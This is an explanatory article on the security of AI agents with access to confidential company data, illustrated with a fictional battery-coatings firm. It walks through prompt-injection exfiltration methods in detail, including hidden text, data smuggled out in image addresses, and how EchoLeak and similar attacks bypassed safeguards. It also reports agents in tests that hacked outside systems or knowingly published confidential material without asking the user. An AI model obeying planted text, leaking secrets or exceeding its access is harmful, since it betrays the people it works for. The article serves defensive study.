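# Security of AI agents with access to sensitive corporate data

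## What AI agents inside a company can read, and who might attack them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a document search, an email account or a program that runs code. Companies use agents to answer questions from their databases, draft reports, write software and analyse experiments, and much of this work requires reading confidential files. Securing the agent means keeping those files from people who should not have them, even though outsiders can send the agent emails, publish web pages that it opens and probe the servers it runs on. Much of this is ordinary computer security, but language models add a less familiar problem. A model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one stretch of text, so text written by an outsider can change what the agent does. Attacks can also come from an attacking AI, which is an AI system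 that targets another party's agent or the systems around it, either under a person's direction or on its own.

Large companies are adopting agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Control seems to lag behind adoption. ITWeb's *AI governance fuels boardroom tension* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 IT, data and security managers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, in which 70% of organisations admitted that automated AI workflows touch sensitive corporate data without full oversight. Veeam, a software vendor with an interest in the answer, commissioned that survey, and many well-run firms would fall short of "full"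 oversight.

Official advice is far more cautious than this practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Using an agent to draft board papers goes beyond what this advice allows.

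### A fictional company with two agents

Tarnbrook is an invented company that makes coatings for battery electrodes. It has 3,000 employees, is listed on a stock exchange, and is in secret talks to buy a smaller competitor.

Tarnbrook's board agent drafts papers for the directors. It can search the finance department's forecasts, the legal department's contracts and deal files, and the mailbox of the company secretary, the officer who organises board meetings. The company's lawyers and bankers write to that mailbox, and so can anyone else who has the address. The agent can also save drafts and send email.

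Board materials are among the most confidential documents a company has. They include the papers, minutes, forecasts, deal documents and succession plans prepared for its directors. OnBoard (2026), a vendor of board software, lists strategic plans, merger investigations, pay reviews, legal opinions and audit findings among the contents of a board book, the bundle that directors read before a meeting. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes AI products that already draft minutes from recordings and condense board books into briefings. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, in which 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months and roughly 30% had used it to summarise board books or meeting materials. The sample is small and the question covered chatbots as well as agents,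 but directors who use a chatbot to summarise a board book still upload its contents. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), writing about the same survey, adds that 49% of directors reported using public or consumer tools for board work, compared with 37% who reported using company-provided tools.

Tarnbrook's research agent works for the laboratory. It reads test results, lab notebooks and the source code of the company's simulation software, and it can change code and run tests on the company's computers. For background, it opens published papers and downloads open-source software. All this is part of Tarnbrook's research pipeline, meaning the unpublished projects, data, code, designs and tests through which a company develops products, together with the systems that run them. The pipeline contains the recipe for the next coating and a record of every recipe that failed, which would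 spare a competitor years of failed experiments. Because the research agent can write as well as read, whoever controls it could alter results or code as well as copy them.

The two agents can message each other. When a quarterly board paper needs a paragraph on the new coating, the board agent requests it from the research agent.

### How company data reaches the model

The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The model in such a system only produces text, and a surrounding program called the harness turns that text into action.

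Suppose Tarnbrook's finance director asks the board agent for a cash-flow paper for the June meeting. The harness first puts three things into the context window, which is all the text the model works from at one moment: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's request), a description of each available tool, and the finance director's request. The model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the file search and the words "cash forecast". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again. The model then calls a tool to open a spreadsheet, and another to search the mailbox for the bank's letter about loan terms. After perhaps twenty calls, it outputs a finished draft and a last call to save it.

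Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe the same loop in general terms in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of research on privacy in agents. The model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats. Lahjouji and Colaco note that the user never sees many of these steps. The finance director sees the request and the draft, but most of the confidential data passes through the steps in between.

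An agent reaches other systems through connectors, which let it read or write in a mailbox, file store or code repository. Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol give connectors a common form. They can include controls that let a user allow a tool for one task only, or allow a sensitive file to be read just once, though the Frontier Model Forum cautions that the protection depends on how carefully each company sets them up.

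A connector also has to log in to the other system. It normally does this with a stored credential, such as a password or a secret key, which proves to the mailbox or database that the request comes from an authorised agent. The credential determines what the agent can reach, regardless of its current task. Lahjouji and Colaco note that an agent often holds wider permissions than any single task requires, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. At Tarnbrook, the credential that lets the agent read the loan contract for the cash-flow paper also gives it access to the acquisition file.

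Many document stores are too large for any context window, so the agent relies on retrieval, which means searching the store and putting the passages found into the context window. In a common design, software converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then converts the agent's query in the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The ranking doesn't depend on who wrote a passage, so if the index covers the company secretary's mailbox, a paragraph from an unknown sender can appear beside one from the finance director's forecast. The index is itself confidential, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text from the embeddings.

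Lahjouji and Colaco list six places where an agent can encounter sensitive data: databases, files, document indexes, tools, the agent's own memory and its messages to other agents. A database may have rules about who can see which rows and columns, but a file usually has none, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. An agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next, can expose one user's secrets in another user's answer. A company could check a simple chatbot for leaks by inspecting only its final answer, but an agent may have disclosed a secret several steps earlier, in a search query to an outside service or a message to another agent.

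### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness sends the model the whole context window as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The system prompt, the finance director's request, the bank's letter and a stranger's email follow one another in that sequence. Developers can put markers around the untrusted parts and train models to prioritize the system prompt, and both measures help. But the markers are also text in the sequence, and the model uses all of the text in the same way, to predict the next token.

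Older systems had a similar weakness, and engineers mostly fixed it. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how the telephone network once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a whistle at the right pitch could control the switch. Engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had the same problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as a command and what counts as data.

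Language models have no such repair. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that there may never be one, because models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. He advises assuming that a model can always be confused, and using conventional software outside it to limit what it can do when that happens. His claim that there may never be a repair is a prediction about a technology that is still changing quickly, so it is less certain than his description of how models handle text today.

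Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes an agent act against the wishes of its user or operator. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI model to approve the application. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system. Exfiltration is moving confidential data to someone who is not allowed to have it. Prompt injection can directly cause exfiltration, as when hidden instructions in an email make an agent forward sensitive messages from the inbox to the email's sender.

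Newer models resist such text better than early ones did, but they are not immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, most of them from the leading developers' 2025 ranges. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Unlike an outsider writing to Tarnbrook, the contestants could see the conversation they were attacking. But an outsider who uses an AI system to write the emails can make a great many attempts.

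### Three routes to a company's agents

An attacking AI can plant text for Tarnbrook's agents to read, impersonate or take over another agent, or break into the servers, databases and accounts around them.

Planting text is the easiest attack, because the attacker only has to put words where the agent will look. An attacker could reach the board agent through an email to the company secretary or its attachment, and the research agent through a published paper or a piece of open-source software. Dziemian and colleagues placed the hostile text for their coding agents in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed code changes, where people outside a software project can plausibly write. If an agent copies planted text into its memory, the text can keep influencing its work long after the original email is gone.

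Attackers can reach one agent through another that it trusts. Agents prove who they are with secret keys, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these where companies leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Someone with the research agent's key could send the board agent requests in its name. An attacker could also take over the research agent itself, for instance with a planted paper, and have it send the requests. The directorate describes a scenario of this kind in which other agents have come to rely on a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow, inherits that agent's permissions, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because they record every action under a trusted agent's name.

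An attacker can break into the systems around the agent without deceiving the model. Anyone who has the mailbox credential, for example, can read the company secretary's email directly. The document index, the database of test results and the machine that runs the harness are also targets, and each connector or tool that the company adds may have flaws. If the systems are poorly separated, an intruder who gets into one can move on to others.

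An attack may combine these routes. A compromised tool can run hostile code on Tarnbrook's machines. It can also feed hostile text to the model, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, because a tool's results go directly into the context window.

### Who might be behind an attack

Several kinds of attackers might want Tarnbrook's files. Criminals could demand a ransom for the board papers, or buy shares in the takeover target before the announcement. The competing bidder would like to know Tarnbrook's highest price, and a rival manufacturer would like the coating recipe. A state building up its own battery industry might want the whole research pipeline and be willing to wait for it. Employees could also be attackers. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-update agent to delete security logs along with its normal work, and the agent does so because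 its permissions allow it. Red-teamers also attack systems, but they do it in the owner's interest, to find weaknesses before others do. They may use the same AI tools as a thief.

An AI system may also break into other systems when nobody has ordered it to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack*, 2026). According to OpenAI, the models had singled out Hugging Face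 as a likely source of material they needed to complete the test.

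## Why access to the most secret data is a separate risk

One argument that giving an agent the most secret files differs in kind from giving it ordinary access starts from the fact that a leaked secret can't be revoked. If someone steals the password to Tarnbrook's meeting-room calendar, the company can cancel it, issue a new one and delete any false bookings, but it can't make someone forget the highest price it will pay for its competitor.

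Companies normally rely on recovery as well as prevention. They restore backups, replace keys and reverse payments. With a secret, almost all of the protection has to work before the disclosure, which is a good reason for stricter rules for an agent that can read secrets than for one that manages a calendar. Cyberhaven's *Agentic AI Whitepaper*, from a company that sells data-security software, takes a different view, describing agents working across poorly mapped data as "a risk multiplier, not a new risk category". This seems right about how secrets escape, since an email that hijacks the board agent could hijack a calendar agent in the same way.

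### Secrets that a company cannot replace

Some secrets expire. Tarnbrook's talks stop being secret when it announces the deal, and its quarterly results when it publishes them. The board can also respond to a leak, for instance by raising its bid or announcing earlier, though such responses have drawbacks. The coating recipe has no expiry date. A rival that learns it can use it for as long as the coating sells, and no court order can make the rival's engineers forget it. A disclosure can also have lasting legal effects under the rules on inside information, legal privilege and trade secrets.

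Very few people are allowed to know the most secret facts, so almost any disclosure of them is a breach. Suppose that 12 of Tarnbrook's 3,000 employees know about the acquisition, while all 3,000 may read the travel policy. The board agent does no harm if it sends a paragraph of the travel policy to the wrong colleague. But if it sends a paragraph about the acquisition to a randomly chosen colleague, there is only a 0.4% chance that the colleague is one of the 12. The breach can happen entirely inside the company.

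Companies also protect secrets by spreading them over many people. Tarnbrook's finance director knows the forecasts, its lawyers know the contract terms and its chemists know the recipe. A thief who wanted everything would have to bribe or deceive several people, any of whom might report it. The board agent can search the forecasts and the contracts and can message the research agent about the coating, so a thief who compromises it may need no one else. System administrators and backup servers often have equally wide access, but the board agent also drafts replies to strangers' emails to the company secretary and could act on instructions in them.

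### Fragments that add up to a secret

Denying the board agent access to the acquisition file wouldn't necessarily keep the acquisition out of its drafts. There may be a bank's letter about extra borrowing in the finance folder, an invoice from merger lawyers in the contracts folder, and a train booking to the competitor's home town in the company secretary's mailbox. None of these documents mentions a purchase, and few employees can see all of them. If the agent includes all three in the same briefing note, the reader can work out that the company plans to buy the competitor.

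An agent's web searches can similarly reveal a secret. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and public web pages. They then gave a second model only the agent's web queries, in order, as a search provider might see them, and had it guess what the private documents said. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth of a company's online traffic in 2020, finds the answer in an internal file, and moves on to a question about an unrelated statistic of 15%. Each query looks harmless on its own, but together they suggest that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

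When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the eavesdropping model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Gurung and colleagues then trained the agent only to solve the tasks, and the figure rose to 51.8%, partly because the trained agent made more searches. When they added a penalty for queries that revealed private information, the figure fell to 6.5%, and the agent still solved more tasks than before any training. This agent also made more searches than the untrained version, but it named the company in 16.8% of them instead of 42.9%. The eavesdropper saw every query, which few real ones would, and the agents were small. The result is still fairly encouraging because it suggests that developers can use training to prevent at least some of the leakage from combined queries.

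The fragments can also come from different agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) defines compositional privacy leakage as harmless-looking outputs from several agents revealing sensitive information only when someone combines them. Tarnbrook's research agent might tell a supplier that the laboratory needs a new solvent by March, while the board agent tells a banker that a product launch depends on one supplier. A filter that checks each message separately would allow both.

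### How reach changes the expected loss

A simple formula connects an agent's access to its risk:

expected loss = chance of compromise × value of what the agent can reach

Suppose the board agent has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a successful attacker gets every file the agent can access, and each exposed file costs Tarnbrook $500 on average. These numbers are invented. If the agent can access 200 files, a compromise would cost $100,000, and the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If it can access 200,000 files, a compromise would cost $100 million, and the expected loss is $1 million a year. The expected loss is a thousand times higher even though the agent is no easier to attack.

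In practice, a few files hold most of the value. Suppose the acquisition papers account for $40 million of the same $100 million, the coating recipe for $50 million, and everything else for $10 million, or about $50 per ordinary file. Which 200 files are involved then matters more than how many there are.

| What the board agent can reach | Value at risk | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 files | $100 million | $1 million |
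| 200 files, including the acquisition papers | about $40 million | about $400,000 |
| 200 ordinary files | about $10,000 | about $100 |

Cutting the number of files by 99.9% reduces the expected loss by only 60% if the acquisition papers are among those that remain. Tarnbrook can't avoid this risk entirely, because an agent that drafts the board paper on the acquisition has to read about it, but it can withhold the recipe from that agent.

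The formula probably understates the danger of wide access. It adds up the files one by one, although some are worth more together. 200 files form 19,900 possible pairs, and 200,000 files form about 20 billion. Nearly all of them reveal nothing new, but nobody can check them all in advance. The chance of compromise probably also rises with wider access, since a wider search brings in more text from strangers. And an average doesn't show how bad the worst year would be. A company of Tarnbrook's size could easily pay $1 million every year, but it might not survive losing $100 million at once.

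### Disclosure with no attacker present

An agent can also disclose secrets during ordinary work. Researchers often judge such disclosures by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender and recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of its setting, even if the same information could properly go to someone else. For example, Tarnbrook's finance director may send the maximum bid to the company's merger lawyers, but sending it to the catering manager would be a breach.

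*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that applies this theory to office work. In each of its 125 tasks, an agent has to find information and send it to someone. The tasks are divided equally among five directions of flow: downward from managers to staff, upward to superiors, lateral between peers, diagonal across parts of an organisation, and external to outsiders. In the standard setting, each task includes four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get. Across the tasks, these secrets include board minutes and acquisition targets. A language model simulates the company's email, chat and calendar, and a model then judges which items the agent's final message discloses.

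Fu and colleagues report three rates. The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed at least one secret, the leakage rate is the share of all secrets that it disclosed, and the conveyance rate is the share of necessary information that it passed on.

| Model | Violation | Leakage | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 8.4% | 76.9% |
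| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the fewest secrets, but it also left out almost half of what the recipients needed. Across models and directions, conveying more of the needed information was moderately correlated with more leakage (0.40). The table has clear exceptions. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 were about equally useful, but Qwen-2.5 violated the norms twice as often.

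Agents leaked more when writing to superiors than when writing to staff, and they were generally most careful with outsiders. This is somewhat reassuring for Tarnbrook, whose board agent writes mainly for directors. But agents were not always careful with outsiders. Fu and colleagues mention one that revealed its side's walk-away price during a negotiation.

Their further tests, on GPT-5, bear directly on the expected-loss formula. The violation rate rose steadily as they increased the number of necessary and secret items from one of each to twelve of each. The share of secrets disclosed fell, but one disclosure is enough to ruin an acquisition. Ordinary impatience from users also raised the violation rate, which almost doubled when the simulated user insisted on thoroughness and listed places to look.

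The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the agents that a company would buy now. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on a benchmark called AgentCIBench. In its 117 scenarios, an agent with access to a person's messages, calendar, to-do list and other applications handles everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a status update. Although nobody attacked the agents, 12 of the 15 disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%.

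Those rates are much higher than a company should expect in daily use, because Goel and Gurevych generated the scenarios with a search procedure that favoured cases in which trial models completed the task and leaked. They advise reading the results as a ranking. Among agents that completed more than three quarters of the tasks, the share of attempted tasks with a leak ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a buyer who compared only task completion would miss these differences. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

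Goel and Gurevych first gave the agents the contents of the applications as text. When they made the two most careful Claude models operate the applications themselves, Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs where it produced a message, and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 included confidential personnel information about three employees in an update for a colleague.

A careful prompt helped much more in one benchmark than in the other. Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, which cut violations only from 27.8% to 21.3% and lowered conveyance to 81.0%. Goel and Gurevych had three models state, before writing, who the recipient was and what that person should receive. Leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents completed more tasks. This may be because newer models follow such instructions better, or because the secrets in CI-Work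 are harder to separate, since the simulator mixes them into long documents.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes ran three unnamed models on 12 routine tasks, with no attacker. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to a business partner, using notes that also recorded that the company was thinking of suing that partner. No model was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. One model handled data safely in all 60 of its runs on Singapore's six tasks when Singapore ran the test, and in 59 of 60 when Korea did. On Korea's six tasks, it was fully safe in only 33 of 55 scored runs when Singapore ran the test, and in 27 of 51 when Korea did.

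Cyberhaven's test of November 2026 came closest to Tarnbrook's situation, because the secrets included board materials. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), the company's researchers asked agents built on five models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents had access to internal documents, some marked confidential. They made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Agents built on the three open-weight models did so in 57 of 60 runs, and those built on the other two in 30 of 40. The agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential but published it anyway.

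Asking the user for approval did little good in this test. Cyberhaven had programmed the simulated user to tell the agents to use their own judgement, so it would never have stopped them. But in 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent hadn't raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied, so even an attentive person would have had no chance to object.

Cyberhaven has an obvious interest in alarming results. It announced a product called Agentic Data Security on 5 November, in the same month as the test, though the test didn't include that product (Cyberhaven, 2026). Human reviewers checked 29 runs and confirmed that confidential information had become public in every one, so the disclosures seem real. But the experiment covered only one simulated company and one task. That task was to publish something, so the 87% figure shouldn't be applied to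 agents that can't publish.

Similar disclosures have happened outside the laboratory. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images on public pages of the code-hosting site GitHub, from developers at over 300 organisations. Developers had asked coding agents to submit their changes for review with screenshots attached, and the agents had posted the screenshots publicly. Some showed billing records, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. Glow is also a security vendor, but its evidence here is real images rather than a simulation. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* retells an anecdote from Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the software company Zoho, about a startup's browser agent that leaked confidential details of an acquisition, including the rival bidder.

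### How agents compare with staff

People leak secrets as well, and many of them do it through AI tools. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports a study by Harmonic Security, which sampled a million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files from 300 AI services between April and June 2025. It found sensitive information in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption Risk Report* (2026) found that 39.7% of all movements of data into AI tools involved sensitive data. The two companies count different events, so their figures aren't reliable estimates of how often staff leak secrets. Cyberhaven also found that 32.3% of ChatGPT use went through personal accounts, where an employer can see and control very little.

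Nearly half of the directors in the survey described earlier reported using public or consumer tools for board work. If Tarnbrook refuses to provide an agent, some of its directors may upload the board book to a chatbot they choose themselves. If it provides one, it can choose a model that leaks less, record every tool call and block outgoing messages. A well-governed agent could therefore be safer than the tools it replaces. We can't tell from the benchmarks how often this is true, because they test agents but not office workers doing the same tasks.

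An agent can also expose a document more widely than a person using a chatbot. If an agent puts a board paper on a public web page, anyone can read it, whereas a director who pastes the same paper into a chatbot discloses it only to the chatbot's provider, which may keep it but has little reason to pass it to a competing bidder.

Good test results provide limited reassurance when a single leak can do so much damage. Sixty safe runs out of 60 are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. Even an agent with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking on each task has a 63% chance of at least one leak over 1,000 tasks, if the failures are independent. A person might well do no better over that many tasks, but usually has access to fewer secrets.

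In the invented figures above, a director who holds only the acquisition papers puts $40 million at risk, while an agent with access to every file puts $100 million at risk. The agent's chance of leaking its material would have to be 40% of the director's for the expected loss to be the same. An agent that could read only the acquisition papers would match the director's expected loss if it were as likely as the director to leak them, and any lower chance of a leak would reduce that loss.

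## How planted text makes an agent give data away

The agents in those benchmarks leaked data by accident. An attacker who plants text for an agent to read can try to choose what the agent discloses and who receives it.

Suppose a stranger wants to know the highest price that Tarnbrook will pay for its competitor. The stranger emails the company secretary a question about the shareholders' meeting and attaches a long document. One paragraph of the document, in white type on a white page, is addressed to whoever prepares the board's papers. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes this trick and a subtler one, which uses characters that a model can read but many programs don't display. The company secretary skims the document and forgets about it, but the board agent's search software adds it to the index.

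A week later, the finance director asks the board agent for a note on the timetable for the June meeting. The agent's search loads part of the stranger's document, including the hidden paragraph, into the context window along with the real timetable. The paragraph is an instruction to find the most sensitive figure on any current transaction and put it in the web address of an image at the foot of the note. If the model follows it, it searches the deal files, finds the maximum bid and writes an image address that contains the number. When the finance director opens the note, the director's computer requests the image from the stranger's server. The server can log the requested address, so the stranger now has the bid.

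The agent could also put the number in a link for the finance director to click, an email to the stranger, or a query to a search service that the stranger runs. All three look much like normal office traffic.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three capabilities that together expose an agent to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Tarnbrook's board agent has all three, because it can read the deal files, search a mailbox that anyone can write to, and send email.

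Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents the leak. If the agent that searches the mailbox can't open the deal files, the stranger's paragraph may still mislead it, but it can't find the bid. If an agent reads the deal files but nothing written by outsiders, the stranger can't give it instructions. If an agent reads both but can't send anything outside the company, the bid stays inside.

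It is difficult to remove every tool an agent could use to send data out. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or even offer the user a link. A company also has to consider its agents together, because two agents that message each other may have all three capabilities between them. The rule only addresses theft, so an agent that cannot send data out can still put a false figure in a board paper or delete a file.

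The trifecta shows where data theft is possible, but not how often an attempt will succeed. In June 2025, Willison thought there was a very good chance that a model would follow a plain request hidden in a web page. Later tests show that newer models ignore most such requests, so attackers need better ones.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that a single email from any outside address could make Copilot send confidential data to an attacker. The team describes the flaw in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

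The victim was an employee who asked Copilot an ordinary work question, for instance about leave of absence, and didn't have to click on anything. The researchers made the email very long and repeated the same instructions under many headings, each on a common office topic, so that a question on any of these topics was likely to retrieve one of the copies.

The researchers found a way around each of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, was supposed to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. It missed this email, which never mentioned AI and was worded like a request to its human recipient. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and wrote the most sensitive information in its context window into a web address.

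Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed links written in a less common format, with the address on a separate line. The researchers used the same format for an image, which a browser loads without a click. The browser would load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own, but a service on one of these, a Microsoft Teams domain, would fetch any address passed to it. The image request went to that service, which forwarded it to the attacker's server with the secret inside. The email had also told Copilot not to cite it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

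The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context window, including the whole chat so far and any emails, files or Teams messages that Copilot had retrieved. The damage would have depended on who was using Copilot and what they asked. For example, a director's question about an acquisition could bring the deal papers into the same context window as the attacker's email. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

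Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia adds that, as far as the team knows, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

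Copilot now strips unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content, one of the changes that Reddy and Gujral describe. Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such flaws by blocking the route the data took out. This works against the reported attack, but the model is as easy to mislead as before.

### The same path in other products

In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's email, calendars and documents. An attacker could hide instructions in a document and share it with an employee. When someone at the company later ran an ordinary search, Gemini would retrieve the document, look for confidential material and send that material out in an image request. Google changed how the product handles retrieved content.

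Two attacks disclosed in January 2026 sent data out by other routes. Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the day's schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could often read. PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on files on a user's computer. Cowork blocked most outside addresses but had to allow Anthropic's own, which let a planted file make it upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's address, like the Teams service in EchoLeak, was a trusted destination that an attacker could also use.

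ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, shows why a company may not notice such a theft. A hidden passage in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the web request came from the service running the agent, so it might not appear in records from the user's browser or the company's computers. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

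New cases appeared throughout 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent, leaked project tickets and internal documents despite companies' own restrictions on web search. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Researchers found all these flaws by deliberately testing particular products, so the cases show what a capable attacker could do but not how often such attacks happen.

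### Why models follow planted text

Developers put markers around text in the context window to show its role, such as the user's request, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ask whether models rely on these markers. A model could resist planted text because it recognises that the text came from a web page, or because the text resembles attacks it saw in training. The second kind of resistance fails against unfamiliar attacks.

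Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and are trained to act on its conclusions. An agent working on a computer that held a file of secrets was asked to summarise a web page. The page contained a fake user command to upload the file to an outside server. In a second version, the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the command. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded the file.

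The plain command succeeded in 0–2% of attacks on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, where it succeeded in 26%. With the forged reasoning, 56–70% of attacks succeeded on every model.

The forgeries worked because they sounded like the target model's own reasoning. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But when another model rewrote the forgeries to remove the target's typical style while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

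To look inside the models, Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They took identical passages of ordinary text and wrapped each one in the markers for every role in turn, so a probe could learn only what the markers themselves do to that activity. For each token *t*, the probe then gives a score that they call Userness:

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h<sub>t</sub>*)

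Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the model's internal activity at that token, and the score is the probe's estimated probability that the token belongs to the user. In four open-weight models, a user's words inside tool markers scored between 76% and 88%. They would have scored close to zero if the markers determined the score. The models' internal activity barely distinguished text that sounded like the user from text that came from the user.

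The Userness scores also predicted whether attempts to steal data would succeed. Ye and colleagues wrapped one command to send out a file in 212 different templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts against an agent. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The command was the same every time, so its content can't explain the difference.

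These measurements show a mechanism behind David C's warning that models don't inherently separate instructions from data, but they don't prove that the weakness is permanent. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the strongest model in the forgery tests was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Ye and colleagues treat how to train models with firmer role boundaries as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a model's resistance to familiar attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

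### False data instead of instructions

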